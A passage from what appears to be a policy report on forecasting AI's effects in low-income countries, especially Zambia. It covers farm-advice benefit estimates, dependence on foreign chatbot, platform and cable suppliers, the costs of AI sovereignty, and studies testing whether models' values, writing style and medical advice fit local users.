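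The earlier split of the national forecast put AI use in rural Zambia at 17% of working-age people in 2035. Suppose half of those users ask about farming, 30% of those who ask are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, and 60% of that group get sound advice and follow it. Then about 1.5% of working-age people would benefit from farm advice (0.17 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6). The last three numbers are invented; a ministry would get them from a farm survey and a small trial. If a credit scheme doubled the share held back mainly by a lack of knowledge, the share who benefit would double too. Raising AI use from 17% to 25% would add less than half as much.

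The table gives starting points for c, the factor that varies most between outcomes.

| Outcome | What usually limits it | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or English scores | Too little practice with feedback | High c; use trial results, but only for supervised programmes |
| Small-business profits | Customers, capital and the owner's judgement | Assume an average gain near zero, with winners and losers |
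| Farm income | Credit, inputs and buyers, as well as knowledge | Count only farmers who can buy inputs and sell a larger crop |
| Cancer survival | Drugs, radiotherapy and surgery | Near zero until treatment is available |
| Price differences between markets | Information, where sellers are free to choose a buyer | Phones have already supplied most of it, so expect little more from AI |

The formula counts only users who gain. Two groups need separate estimates: users who are worse off, such as the weaker Kenyan businesses, and people who never use AI but are affected by it, as fishermen without phones were when others sold elsewhere. If a third of a town's shopkeepers use AI to advertise better and win customers from the rest, the formula counts their gain, but the town's total sales may not change.

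## Forecasting dependence on foreign suppliers

A farm advice line can reach the right people and raise their harvests, then stop because a foreign company changes its terms. A country is dependent on a supplier when it relies on that supplier and cannot easily resist its prices or terms, or replace it if it withdraws. Phones also made African countries dependent on foreign companies, but governments had more power over phone companies than they have over AI suppliers.

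### Who owned the phone networks

Foreign companies ran much of Africa's mobile industry. According to Developing Telecoms, two of Zambia's main operators belong to MTN, a South African group, and Airtel Africa, whose Indian parent, Bharti Airtel, has moved to raise its stake. Another, Zamtel, is state-owned. In Kenya, Vodafone of Britain and its South African subsidiary Vodacom held shares in Safaricom.

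Chinese companies supplied most of the equipment for Africa's mobile networks. Huawei and ZTE built more than 50 third-generation (3G) networks in more than 36 African countries, including Zambia, according to The EastAfrican's *Africa embraces Huawei despite security concerns*. For 4G, 256 Business News' *Chinese telecom solutions suit African pockets* cites a researcher's estimate that Huawei alone built about 70% of the continent's networks. Nanyang Technological University's *Enterprise focus will be key to African 5G success* gives the same 70% for all Chinese technology, so the exact share is uncertain. Chinese state banks often lent the money. IDE-JETRO's *China in Africa* explains that Chinese suppliers entered each market early, which put them in a good position to win later upgrades.

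Vodafone also owned the M-Pesa brand and developed the product for its first thirteen years. In April 2020 Safaricom and Vodacom bought both through a joint company, and management of the platform moved to Kenya (Vodafone, *Vodacom and Safaricom to accelerate M-Pesa expansion*, 2020). The price was about €12 million, and the deal saved the two companies royalties (ITWeb Africa, *Vodacom, Safaricom M-Pesa focused JV completed*). That is 30 euro cents for each of M-Pesa's 40 million users. The price was probably so low because the African operators already had most of what made M-Pesa valuable, including its agents, customers and licences.

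Governments could put pressure on foreign operators because the towers, shops and radio licences were in the country. In 2015 Nigeria fined MTN $5.2 billion for failing to cut off 5.1 million unregistered SIM cards. MTN negotiated the fine down to about $1.7 billion and agreed to list its Nigerian business on the Lagos stock exchange, which it did in 2019. Tanzania passed a law requiring operators to sell a quarter of their shares to the public. Zambia sold 75% of Zamtel to a Libyan company in 2010 and took it back in 2012. Many governments also taxed airtime and mobile money. But an investor who fears a seizure or a sudden fine may build fewer towers.

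A company that offers a chatbot in Zambia may have no licence, office, staff or equipment there. The government can order operators to block the service, but that mainly harms its own citizens. It can tax payments to foreign companies, though most users pay nothing. Zambia's market is also too small for a company with hundreds of millions of users to worry about losing it.

### What an AI service is made of

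When a Zambian farmer asks a chatbot a question on WhatsApp, the message travels over a local phone network, through fibre across a neighbouring country, and usually along an undersea cable to a data centre abroad. A model running on specialised chips produces the answer, which comes back the same way. A failure anywhere along this route stops the service.

The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (the full *World Development Report* for 2026) divides AI into five layers: applications, models, data, infrastructure and hardware. The table leaves out data and adds messaging platforms and cables, which matter a great deal where people reach AI through WhatsApp.

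| Layer | Who supplies it | What Zambia could do if supply stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and AMD design most of those used for training; Taiwan leads in making them; one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced | Keep using chips it already has |
| Data centres and cloud services | Mostly American and Chinese companies | Rent from another company |
| Models | Mostly American and Chinese companies | Switch to another model, or run an open-weight one |
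| Applications | Many companies, some of them local | Commission a replacement |
| Messaging platforms | Meta, through WhatsApp | Move users to text messages, calls or another app, slowly |
| Undersea cables | Groups of telephone and technology companies | Use another route or a satellite link |

A low-income country cannot afford to build its own advanced chip industry, or data centres on the scale of the largest American companies. Each of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines costs at least $220 million. The five largest American data centre companies expect to spend more than $750 billion in 2026, about 27 times Zambia's yearly output.

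Researchers at Oxford mapped AI computing power by checking which data centre locations of nine large cloud companies offer AI chips. They found 132 such locations in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries could train models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies run 87 of the locations, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, The Decoder reports. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the resulting map as a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Most low-income countries are in the Compute Desert.

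OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that the counts show whether a location has a given kind of chip but not how many, so a site with a hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The counts also leave out private and government data centres.

A data centre inside a country may still be subject to a foreign government's demands, because both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data held abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States and recorded who operates each one. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator, so among projects with a known operator the American share by value was about 75%. In Zambia, Richardson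 and colleagues found Chinese operators but no American ones.

### Four shocks

In 2018 Google cut the free allowance for maps embedded in other websites from 25,000 views a day to about 28,000 a month, and raised the price of each additional thousand views from $0.50 to $7. Many small sites moved to OpenStreetMap, a free map made by volunteers. Developers who had built on Google's maps had to rewrite part of their software to switch, so those with the least time and money were the least able to leave.

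The same could happen with AI, but falling costs and competition make it less likely for basic chatbots. Björkegren estimated that running the model for 100 exchanges in a text-message service costs about $0.09. At that rate, a person who has 100 exchanges every month costs the supplier about $1.08 a year. Serving all of Zambia's roughly 1.6 million AI users at this level would cost about $1.7 million a year, which a large company can easily afford if it wants the market. Price rises are more likely for advanced features and for services that have built their software around one supplier.

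On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp to exclude companies that offer general-purpose AI. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) lists the assistants that people could use there until January 2026, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke. Meta's own assistant remained available after the change.

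The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, opened an investigation into Meta in December 2025. Meta offered rivals paid access to WhatsApp in March and one free month in May (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). The Commission judged that the fee had the same effect as a ban, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for disobeying it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

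Regulators were worried because Meta kept its own assistant on WhatsApp while its rivals had to leave. Meta said it would appeal the Commission's interim order because it lets OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that ordinary European businesses pay for, which is a reasonable complaint. Meta also argued that technical pressures justified the ban, but the Commission rejected that argument in the full decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

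African regulators acted too, but more slowly. On 17 February 2026, the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc, announced an investigation into Meta after a complaint by AdLegal, a Ugandan advocacy group (Digital Policy Alert, *COMESA Competition and Consumer Commission announced investigation into Meta Platforms*). The investigation covers 19 countries, including Zambia. It was still under way in June, and the EU's order had put COMESA under renewed pressure to act (Natoolo, *COMESA Watchdog Intensifies Probe Into Meta*). The EU had ordered a remedy about five months after the ban took effect, but Zambians were still waiting for one.

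Meta's rules probably allow a ministry's farm advice line, because they target general-purpose assistants. The chatbot that teachers in Sierra Leone used is harder to classify. It answered only questions about education, but these can cover most subjects, and Meta makes the initial decision about what counts as general-purpose.

**A government or company withdraws a product.** In 2019 the United States restricted American companies' sales to Huawei. Connecting Africa's *African Operators, Governments Show Faith in Huawei* described a "wait-and-see atmosphere" across the continent. The networks Huawei had already built kept running, but its new phones came without Google's apps. Unlike installed equipment, a service that runs abroad can stop working overnight for existing customers.

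American export policy has focused on chips so far. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries, including Zambia, could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The rule would have mattered much more to a government trying to build its own data centre than to Zambians using chatbots that run in American ones, who would hardly have been affected. A country that pursues self-sufficiency may therefore face more risk from export controls, at least until it has the chips.

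Companies can also withhold products for reasons unrelated to any country. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. People kept the models they already had, so the effect on a low-income country is a delay in getting better ones. A few months' delay hardly matters to a farm advice line, but it could postpone the launch of a service waiting for a model that can understand Bemba speech.

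People switch to other chatbots when the best-known ones are unavailable. Microsoft found that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

Calls and texts within a country can continue when undersea cables break, but a chatbot whose model runs abroad stops working if the country loses its international connection. If the connection only slows, text chatbots are affected less than voice or video because they need little data. In March 2024, damage to four cables off West Africa disrupted the internet in about a dozen countries. In May, breaks in two cables along Africa's east coast slowed it in Kenya, Tanzania and several of their neighbours. Traffic moved to other cables within days, though repairs took weeks. Zambia has no coast, so its traffic also depends on fibre in neighbouring countries.

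### Scoring Zambia's dependence

A dependence score should combine how concentrated the suppliers are, how long users need to switch, and how much they lose in the meantime. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A market with one supplier scores 1, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 0.1. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. The 132 AI data centre locations in the Oxford count score 0.52 when grouped by the owner's nationality (0.66² + 0.30² + 0.05²).

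The squares have a useful meaning. If large suppliers are more likely to be hit by a shock, in proportion to their size, the sum of squares is the average share of users that one shock cuts off. The days of service an average user loses are then

days lost per shock = (s₁² + s₂² + …) × d × h

Each s is a supplier's share, d is the number of days without a replacement (the time needed to switch minus any notice the supplier gives), and h is the share of the service's value that users lose while they wait. Multiplying by the yearly chance of the shock gives the days lost in an average year.

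Nobody publishes chatbot market shares for Zambia. Suppose that ChatGPT has 60% of users, Google's Gemini and Meta AI 15% each, DeepSeek 5% and one other American chatbot 5%. The index is 0.41. But an American government order to leave would remove all the American companies at once, so the index should be calculated from shares by country. American companies together have 95% of the market, which raises the index to 0.91.

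The table applies the formula to those chatbots, to a ministry's advice line on WhatsApp for 100,000 farmers, and to a clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own computer. For the cable break, it assumes that three routes carry 50%, 30% and 20% of Zambia's traffic. The other inputs are also assumptions, guided by the real events where possible. For example, moving the farm line off WhatsApp might take eight months, and Meta gave about three months' notice of its ban.

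| Service and shock | Concentration | Days without a replacement | Value lost meanwhile | Days lost per shock | Yearly chance | Days lost in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chatbots: one company leaves | 0.41 | 7 | 50% | 1.4 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Personal chatbots: all companies from one country leave | 0.91 | 30 | 50% | 14 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Farm line: WhatsApp shuts it out | 1 | 150 | 80% | 120 | 10% | 12 |
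| Farm line: model supplier cuts it off | 1 | 30 | 100% | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Farm line: cable breaks | 0.38 | 14 | 50% | 2.7 | 30% | 0.8 |
| Clinic's own computer breaks down | 1 | 60 | 100% | 60 | 20% | 12 |

People can switch chatbots in minutes, so personal use is much less fragile than its concentration among a few suppliers suggests. A national adoption forecast therefore doesn't need to be lowered to account for dependence on foreign suppliers in a typical year. Its range should extend lower, though, because a 1% yearly chance that all American companies leave adds up to about 9% over the nine years to 2035.

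For the farm line, the messaging platform is a greater risk than the model, although public debate about AI dependence is mostly about models and chips. A ministry could replace the model in a month, but changing platforms would mean teaching 100,000 farmers to use a new channel. The clinic's row shows that owning the equipment replaces foreign risks with local ones. A spare computer would remove most of the local risk for a few thousand dollars.

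The formula leaves out the financial cost of switching, which can be larger than the loss of service. If each farmer asks 20 questions a month, moving them from WhatsApp to ordinary text messages would cost about $1.3 million a year at the prices Björkegren found, compared with about $22,000 a year for running the model.

### What Zambia would pay

The import bill depends on how many people and organisations pay for AI, which nobody has measured in Zambia. The estimate below assumes that 13.1% of 12 million working-age people use AI now and that 31% of 16 million will in 2035. It also assumes that individual subscribers pay $10 a month and employers pay $20 a month for each worker's licence.

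| Payments abroad per year | 2026 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual subscriptions (2% of users now, 5% in 2035) | $3.8 million | $30 million |
| Licences for office workers (40,000 now, 150,000 in 2035) | $9.6 million | $36 million |
| Models for public services (10 the size of the farm line now, 30 in 2035) | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | About $14 million | About $66 million |

The 2026 total is about 0.05% of Zambia's yearly output. The bill leaves out smartphones, which Zambians also import and which cost far more. It also leaves out fees for messages and data, which go to operators in Zambia, though foreign shareholders take part of the profit.

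If every free chatbot began to charge $3 a month and half of the free users stopped, adoption would fall from 13.1% to about 6.7%. The bill would triple to about $41 million, which is still only 0.15% of output. The loss of use would matter much more to the country than the extra payments, so a ministry worried about dependence should care more about interruptions than about the trade balance.

### Open-weight models

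Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, whatever its developer does later. DeepSeek released its model under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell copies of it. Microsoft reports that DeepSeek is becoming popular across Africa, helped by promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei.

A Zambian who uses DeepSeek's free chatbot depends on a Chinese company, just as a ChatGPT user depends on an American one. A ministry becomes more independent only if it, or a company it chooses, runs the downloaded model on computers other than DeepSeek's. Even so, use of the free chatbot lowers Zambia's concentration index by supplier country. If DeepSeek had 30% of Zambian users and American companies 70%, the index would fall from 0.91 to 0.58.

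The supply of new open models may shrink. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that are open fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. Meta, once the best-known supplier of open models, paused work on its largest one and released its next model, Muse Spark, as a closed product. Training costs are rising, and a company that gives its model away has to recover them elsewhere.

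Some tasks need newer models more than others. Advice about when to plant maize changes slowly, so a model downloaded in 2026 could still be useful in 2030 if the ministry keeps its information on seeds, pests and prices up to date. The same model would become less useful sooner for detecting fraud or defending a network, because the attackers will be using newer models. A forecaster should therefore ask how quickly each service would suffer if no better open model appeared.

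Few organisations in low-income countries have the chips, steady power and engineers to run the model themselves, so most would rent a foreign company's computers. The ministry would still gain the ability to switch companies, because several can run the same model.

### Interchangeable suppliers

Payment systems offer a model for reducing dependence without building everything at home. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is a public system that lets a customer of one bank or app pay a customer of any other. Private companies compete to offer the apps, and none can lock users in because all the apps connect to the same system. UPI handled about 70% of India's digital payments by number in the 2023–24 financial year. Brazil's central bank has run a similar system, Pix, since 2020, and required the larger banks to join.

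M-Pesa had shown the opposite risk. When one company's customers can easily pay only each other, its size keeps rivals out.

AI lacks a body that could impose a UPI. India and Brazil could set the rules because banks need a licence to operate there, and Zambia has no such hold over OpenAI or Google. But a ministry can get much of the benefit through its own contracts and software:

1. Send every question through a small program that the ministry controls, which passes it to a model. Changing the model then means changing one setting.
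2. Keep the instructions, farm information and records of past questions on the ministry's side, so that they don't stay with the old supplier.
3. Write a set of test questions and have local experts mark the answers of at least two models, preferably from companies in different countries.
4. Register users by phone number with their consent, and offer at least two channels, so that the ministry can reach them if one closes.

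Testing takes up most of the switching time. Suppose there are 500 test questions in each of four languages, and two reviewers each spend three minutes on every answer, for a total of 200 hours. If the ministry does this testing in advance, it can change models in a day instead of a month, and the number of days the farm line can expect to lose each year because of its model supplier falls from three to about 0.1.

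Having two suppliers helps less if both depend on the same company further up the supply chain. A Kenyan and a South African chatbot may run on the same American model or in the same data centre. The ministry should ask each supplier what it relies on and calculate the concentration at each layer of that chain.

### The case for sovereignty

Besides a choice of suppliers, many governments want "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the data centres, models and data that their countries use. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that export controls, sanctions and the dominance of a few platforms have shown that decisions made elsewhere can restrict access to computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists spying, sabotage, price rises and political interference as dangers of relying on data centres that foreigners own or host. Being able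 to switch suppliers protects a country against trouble with one company, but offers little protection if all the suppliers' governments act together or an internet cable breaks.

The World Bank warns that pursuing sovereignty could become a "development trap". It gives three reasons.

- **It often fails.** A local data centre still needs foreign chips and software, and the company that runs it may answer to a foreign government.
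- **It creates trouble at home.** Data centres need a great deal of power and water. Residents of Johor, in Malaysia, have protested against their rapid spread. A private company can build elsewhere, but a government that has promised a national data centre cannot.
- **It wastes money.** Much of the cost is fixed, so each country that builds its own system pays more per user than it would by sharing. The smallest and poorest countries pay most.

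The World Bank recommends using several suppliers whose products work together, along with open models and alliances with other countries. It accepts that some dependence will remain.

Minerals give poor countries limited bargaining power. Zambia exports copper, which is used for wiring in chips. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces more than half of the world's tantalum, which is used in parts of advanced chips. But most countries that mine these metals do not refine them to the standard chipmakers need, and copper buyers can find other suppliers.

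National models are the weakest form of sovereignty for a low-income country. A model trained from scratch is expensive and soon falls behind. Adapting an open-weight model to local languages costs much less and gives nearly the same control, since the country keeps a copy of the adapted model. Language and values are stronger reasons to build a national model than security of supply.

Shared regional computing makes more sense, because the cost of a data centre hardly changes with use. Suppose one costs $5 million a year to run and can handle a billion questions. If Zambia alone used it for 100 million questions, each would cost five cents. If eight countries of the same size shared it, each question would cost about 0.6 cents. Björkegren estimates that running a model costs about 0.09 cents an exchange, so even the shared centre would be several times as expensive, and its users would pay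 the difference for security. The countries would also depend on one another, and on the one that hosts the machines.

*Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a compromise in which countries pool just enough computing power to make their dependence reversible, without trying to build every layer of AI technology themselves. A forecaster can treat choosing the size of this reserve as an insurance problem.

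If the farm line is worth $20 a year to each of its 100,000 farmers, or $2 million in total, losing access to every foreign model for six months would cost them $1 million. At a 2% chance each year, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. A $40,000 computer running a tested open-weight model, replaced every four years, would cost about $10,000 a year plus power and part of a technician's time. The computer is roughly worth buying for the farm line alone, and clearly so if a dozen public services share it. A $50 million national data centre that lasts ten years would cost $5 million a year before operating costs. By the same reasoning, it would be justified only if the services at risk were worth about $500 million a year.

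## Testing whether a model's values fit its users

A country could have several AI suppliers and still get answers that do not suit its people. The history of phones is little help in forecasting this, because phones carried their users' own words. A Zambian who rang her brother heard his opinions, regardless of who owned the network. A chatbot writes its own replies, which contain judgements such as how humbly to address a headmaster or whether a child with a fever needs a blood test. Mostly foreign developers and mostly foreign text shape those judgements. Imported textbooks and television are closer precedents, but people could not ask them for advice on private matters.

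Value mismatch occurs when the judgements and norms a model expresses or acts on differ from those of its users. It takes at least three forms, which need different tests.

| Mismatch | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinions | A model rates democracy above a strong economy where most people say the reverse | Put survey questions to the model and compare its answers with people's |
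| Default advice and style | An Indian writer who accepts a model's suggestions describes Diwali without its rituals | Compare what people write with and without the model |
| Professional norms | A medical assistant recommends laboratory tests that local doctors think pointless | Have local professionals judge its advice on real cases, then check the results |

A model can pass one test and fail another. For example, its answers about marriage might match most Zambians' views, but it might still recommend a drug that no Zambian clinic stocks.

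### The survey test

The test of stated opinions borrows from social science and has four steps.

1. Choose questions that a survey has already put to representative samples in many countries. The usual sources are the World Values Survey, an academic project, and the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center in Washington.
2. Put each question to the model with its answer options, and record how often it chooses each one. Some models let researchers read the probability of each option directly. With others, researchers ask the same question many times and count.
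3. Work out what share of people in each country chose each option.
4. Score how alike the two sets of shares are, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), and average the scores over all the questions.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, ran this test with 2,556 questions on a model made by Anthropic, where they worked. For the fourth step they subtracted a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon distance from 1:

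similarity = 1 − √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

P is the model's set of shares, Q is the country's, and M is their average. H is entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. It is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the options, where p is each option's share, so it is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people split evenly between two.

One question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If we treat every other reply as a single answer, the average of the two shares is 42.2%. The entropies are 0.98 for the average, 0.10 for the model and 0.66 for Russia. Subtracting half the model's entropy and half Russia's from that of the average gives 0.98 − 0.05 − 0.33 = 0.60. The square root is 0.78, and the similarity is one minus that, or 0.22. The table repeats the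 calculation for the two other countries whose shares Durmus and colleagues give.

| | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 |

The model does not match Americans well either, because it gave nearly the same answer every time while Americans split roughly 60 to 40. A model that always picks one option will be a poor match for any country with a divided public, even if it picks the more popular side.

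### What the surveys found

Across all the questions, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its training text was mostly English, and the people who rated its answers during training were mostly North American.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which they later extended to models released up to May 2024. They used the ten survey questions behind a well-known map of world cultures to place five OpenAI models on it beside 107 countries and territories. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for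 gender equality. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan.

OpenAI has since replaced these models, so nobody should use their scores in a forecast made today. The trend across them is more useful. The average distance between a model and a country was 2.39 for GPT-3, released in 2020, and 2.42 for GPT-4o, released in 2024. All five models leaned towards self-expression values. Models became far more capable over those years but the distance did not shrink, so a forecaster should not assume that it will shrink merely because models improve.

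*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), a later comparison of many models, found instead that when models answered on behalf of particular countries, their answers for every country clustered near the middle of each scale. A model would then score well on a country whose people hold middling views even if it knew nothing about that country, so the researchers adjusted their scores for this pull towards the average.

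The survey data on people's values is also weak for many low-income countries. Zambia took part in the World Values Survey in 2007 but not in the next two rounds, so its answers are nearly twenty years old. Afrobarometer interviews Zambians every few years and is the better source for the topics it covers.

### Answers that change with the question

The most serious objection to these surveys is that a model's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Neither change affects a question's meaning, yet each often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between two countries' populations, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

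Khan and colleagues also tested the models' unstated preferences by having them judge pairs of job application letters. In some pairs, for example, one letter was rewritten to stress individual achievement and the other to stress the group. The models' preferences changed when the researchers asked for reasons before the rating, or told the model to act as a careers adviser instead of a hiring manager.

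In another experiment, the researchers revisited a published finding that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries above others. The model ranked countries when it had four options and no neutral one, but when the researchers added "no preference", it chose that every time. They also found that, among both people and models, agreement on one or two cultural dimensions hardly predicts agreement on the rest. A model that matches Zambians on respect for authority may not match them on family or religion.

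Given these results, neither a single score in a single format nor a small difference between countries is enough to support a conclusion. Other uses of the test may still be valid, and Khan and colleagues deny that such evaluations are "fundamentally invalid". A gap is more believable if it keeps its direction under every wording and order. The lean that Tao and colleagues found held on average across ten wordings for the four newer models, although they varied the description of the person answering and not the order of the options. Durmus and colleagues found a similar lean in another company's model using over 250 times as many questions, which makes it less likely that the lean is an accident of the format.

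A ministry testing a model for Zambia should ask each question in both orders and both answer styles, include a neutral option, and report the whole range of scores. If changing the format shifts a country's score by more than the difference between Zambia's and Britain's scores, the test cannot show which country's opinions the model is closer to.

Even a stable score has limited value, because few people ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a statement. Tao and colleagues caution that survey answers may not predict what a model does in an ordinary conversation. Experiments that measure what people write and do with a model are therefore better evidence.

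### Writing with a model's suggestions

The clearest experiment on style is reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). It involved 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote three short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 participants chosen at random saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key.

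The researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how similar the embeddings were. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Suggestions moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing about twice as much as they moved Americans' writing towards Indians' (0.22 standard deviations against 0.12).

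A simple program that guessed the writer's country from the essay was right 90.6% of the time when the essay was written without suggestions and 83.5% when it was written with them. On the leave request, which has no festivals or dishes to reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

Indians who described Diwali unaided tended to mention worship and ritual, while those who had the model's suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi. No Indian chose sushi without suggestions, but three of 36 did with them. Indians also needed more suggestions than Americans to speed up their writing by the same amount.

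The sample is small, and more than four fifths of the Indian participants had a degree. The published significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, though the same 118 people wrote them all. The accuracy figures show an effect in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

A newer experiment suggests that whole drafts change a writer's style even more. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they could start from an AI draft, one blunt and the other indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100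 words.

| Change in markers per 100 words, compared with the unaided email | Blunt draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| American writers | 0.5 | 4.9 |

(The table gives the size of each change, whatever its direction.)

A draft in a style unlike the writer's own changed the email far more than one in a similar style, partly because a similar draft leaves little to change. The researchers also picked the most contrasting drafts they could find, so everyday drafts should have a smaller effect. But on average, more than 85% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft. Indian participants in the earlier experiment, who got short suggestions, took 53% of their text from the model. The influence on style will probably grow as software moves from finishing sentences to writing whole messages.

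The effect on Americans means that the problem goes beyond non-Western people using Western models. A Zambian who switched from an American chatbot to a Chinese one would probably exchange one foreign style for another.

Tracking such changes across a whole country is harder than measuring them in an experiment. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier finding by Liu that one group of Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared. Replacing every comment with a random one of the same length reproduced 81% of the apparent change, so most of it came from a change in how much the users wrote. They did not rate any of the studies like Agarwal's, which compare groups at one date using better embeddings, as at risk from this error. A study of whether Zambian newspapers are converging on American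 prose should first run the same check on text length.

### Advice learned in other clinics

A mismatch in professional norms can do the most damage, and the best evidence is from Kano, in northern Nigeria. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) followed 660 patients at two private clinics. A health worker with three years' training examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then could revise it after a language model commented on it. A doctor independently examined the same patient, gave the actual treatment, and later judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also tested for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia in patients with relevant symptoms, to see which tests would have found something.

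| Test | Plans that included it, health worker alone | After the model's comments | Doctor's own plans | Patients with symptoms and an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.6% |
| Urinary infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

The model's comments led health workers to order fewer malaria tests and more of the other two. Tests that doctors judged unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients, even though the team had written the model's instructions to discourage excessive testing. The team had already examined this problem in *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic* (McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues, 2024).

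The trial could not show whether the model ordered extra tests because it had learned the habits of rich-country hospitals, where tests are cheap and plentiful, or through ordinary error. Local doctors ordered anaemia tests for 4.5% of patients when 10.9% had abnormal results, so more testing could have been an improvement. But the model's extra tests went mostly to the wrong people, and the share of patients with undetected anaemia fell only from 10.0% to 9.8%. A test of professional norms therefore needs to measure medical results as well as local opinion, since either the model or the local custom may be wrong.

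Health workers were poor at filtering the model's advice. They followed about a third of its recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Yet they reported that the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases, so measuring user satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

A model can also be too cautious for its users. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of medical advice for Nigerian primary care, points out that a model may spot every emergency and still refer so many mild cases that hospitals cannot cope. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a day, five of them emergencies, and the nearest hospital can take 15. A model that refers all five, plus 30% of the others, would send 33 or 34, yet look very safe in a test that counts only missed emergencies. *IyawoBench v2.0* proposes weighting each kind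 of error by its local consequences. An earlier version, *IyàwóBench* (2026), was written because no validated test of this kind reflected local diseases, equipment and guidelines. Most ministries would have to build their own tests.

### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is to name the user's country in the instructions. When Tao and colleagues asked models to answer as someone born and living in a given country, the three newest models moved closer to the real answers for 71 to 81% of countries. The distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Finland was one of the five countries where the fit worsened most, and four of those five had been close to the model's default answers. This pattern is mildly encouraging for African countries, which started far from the default.

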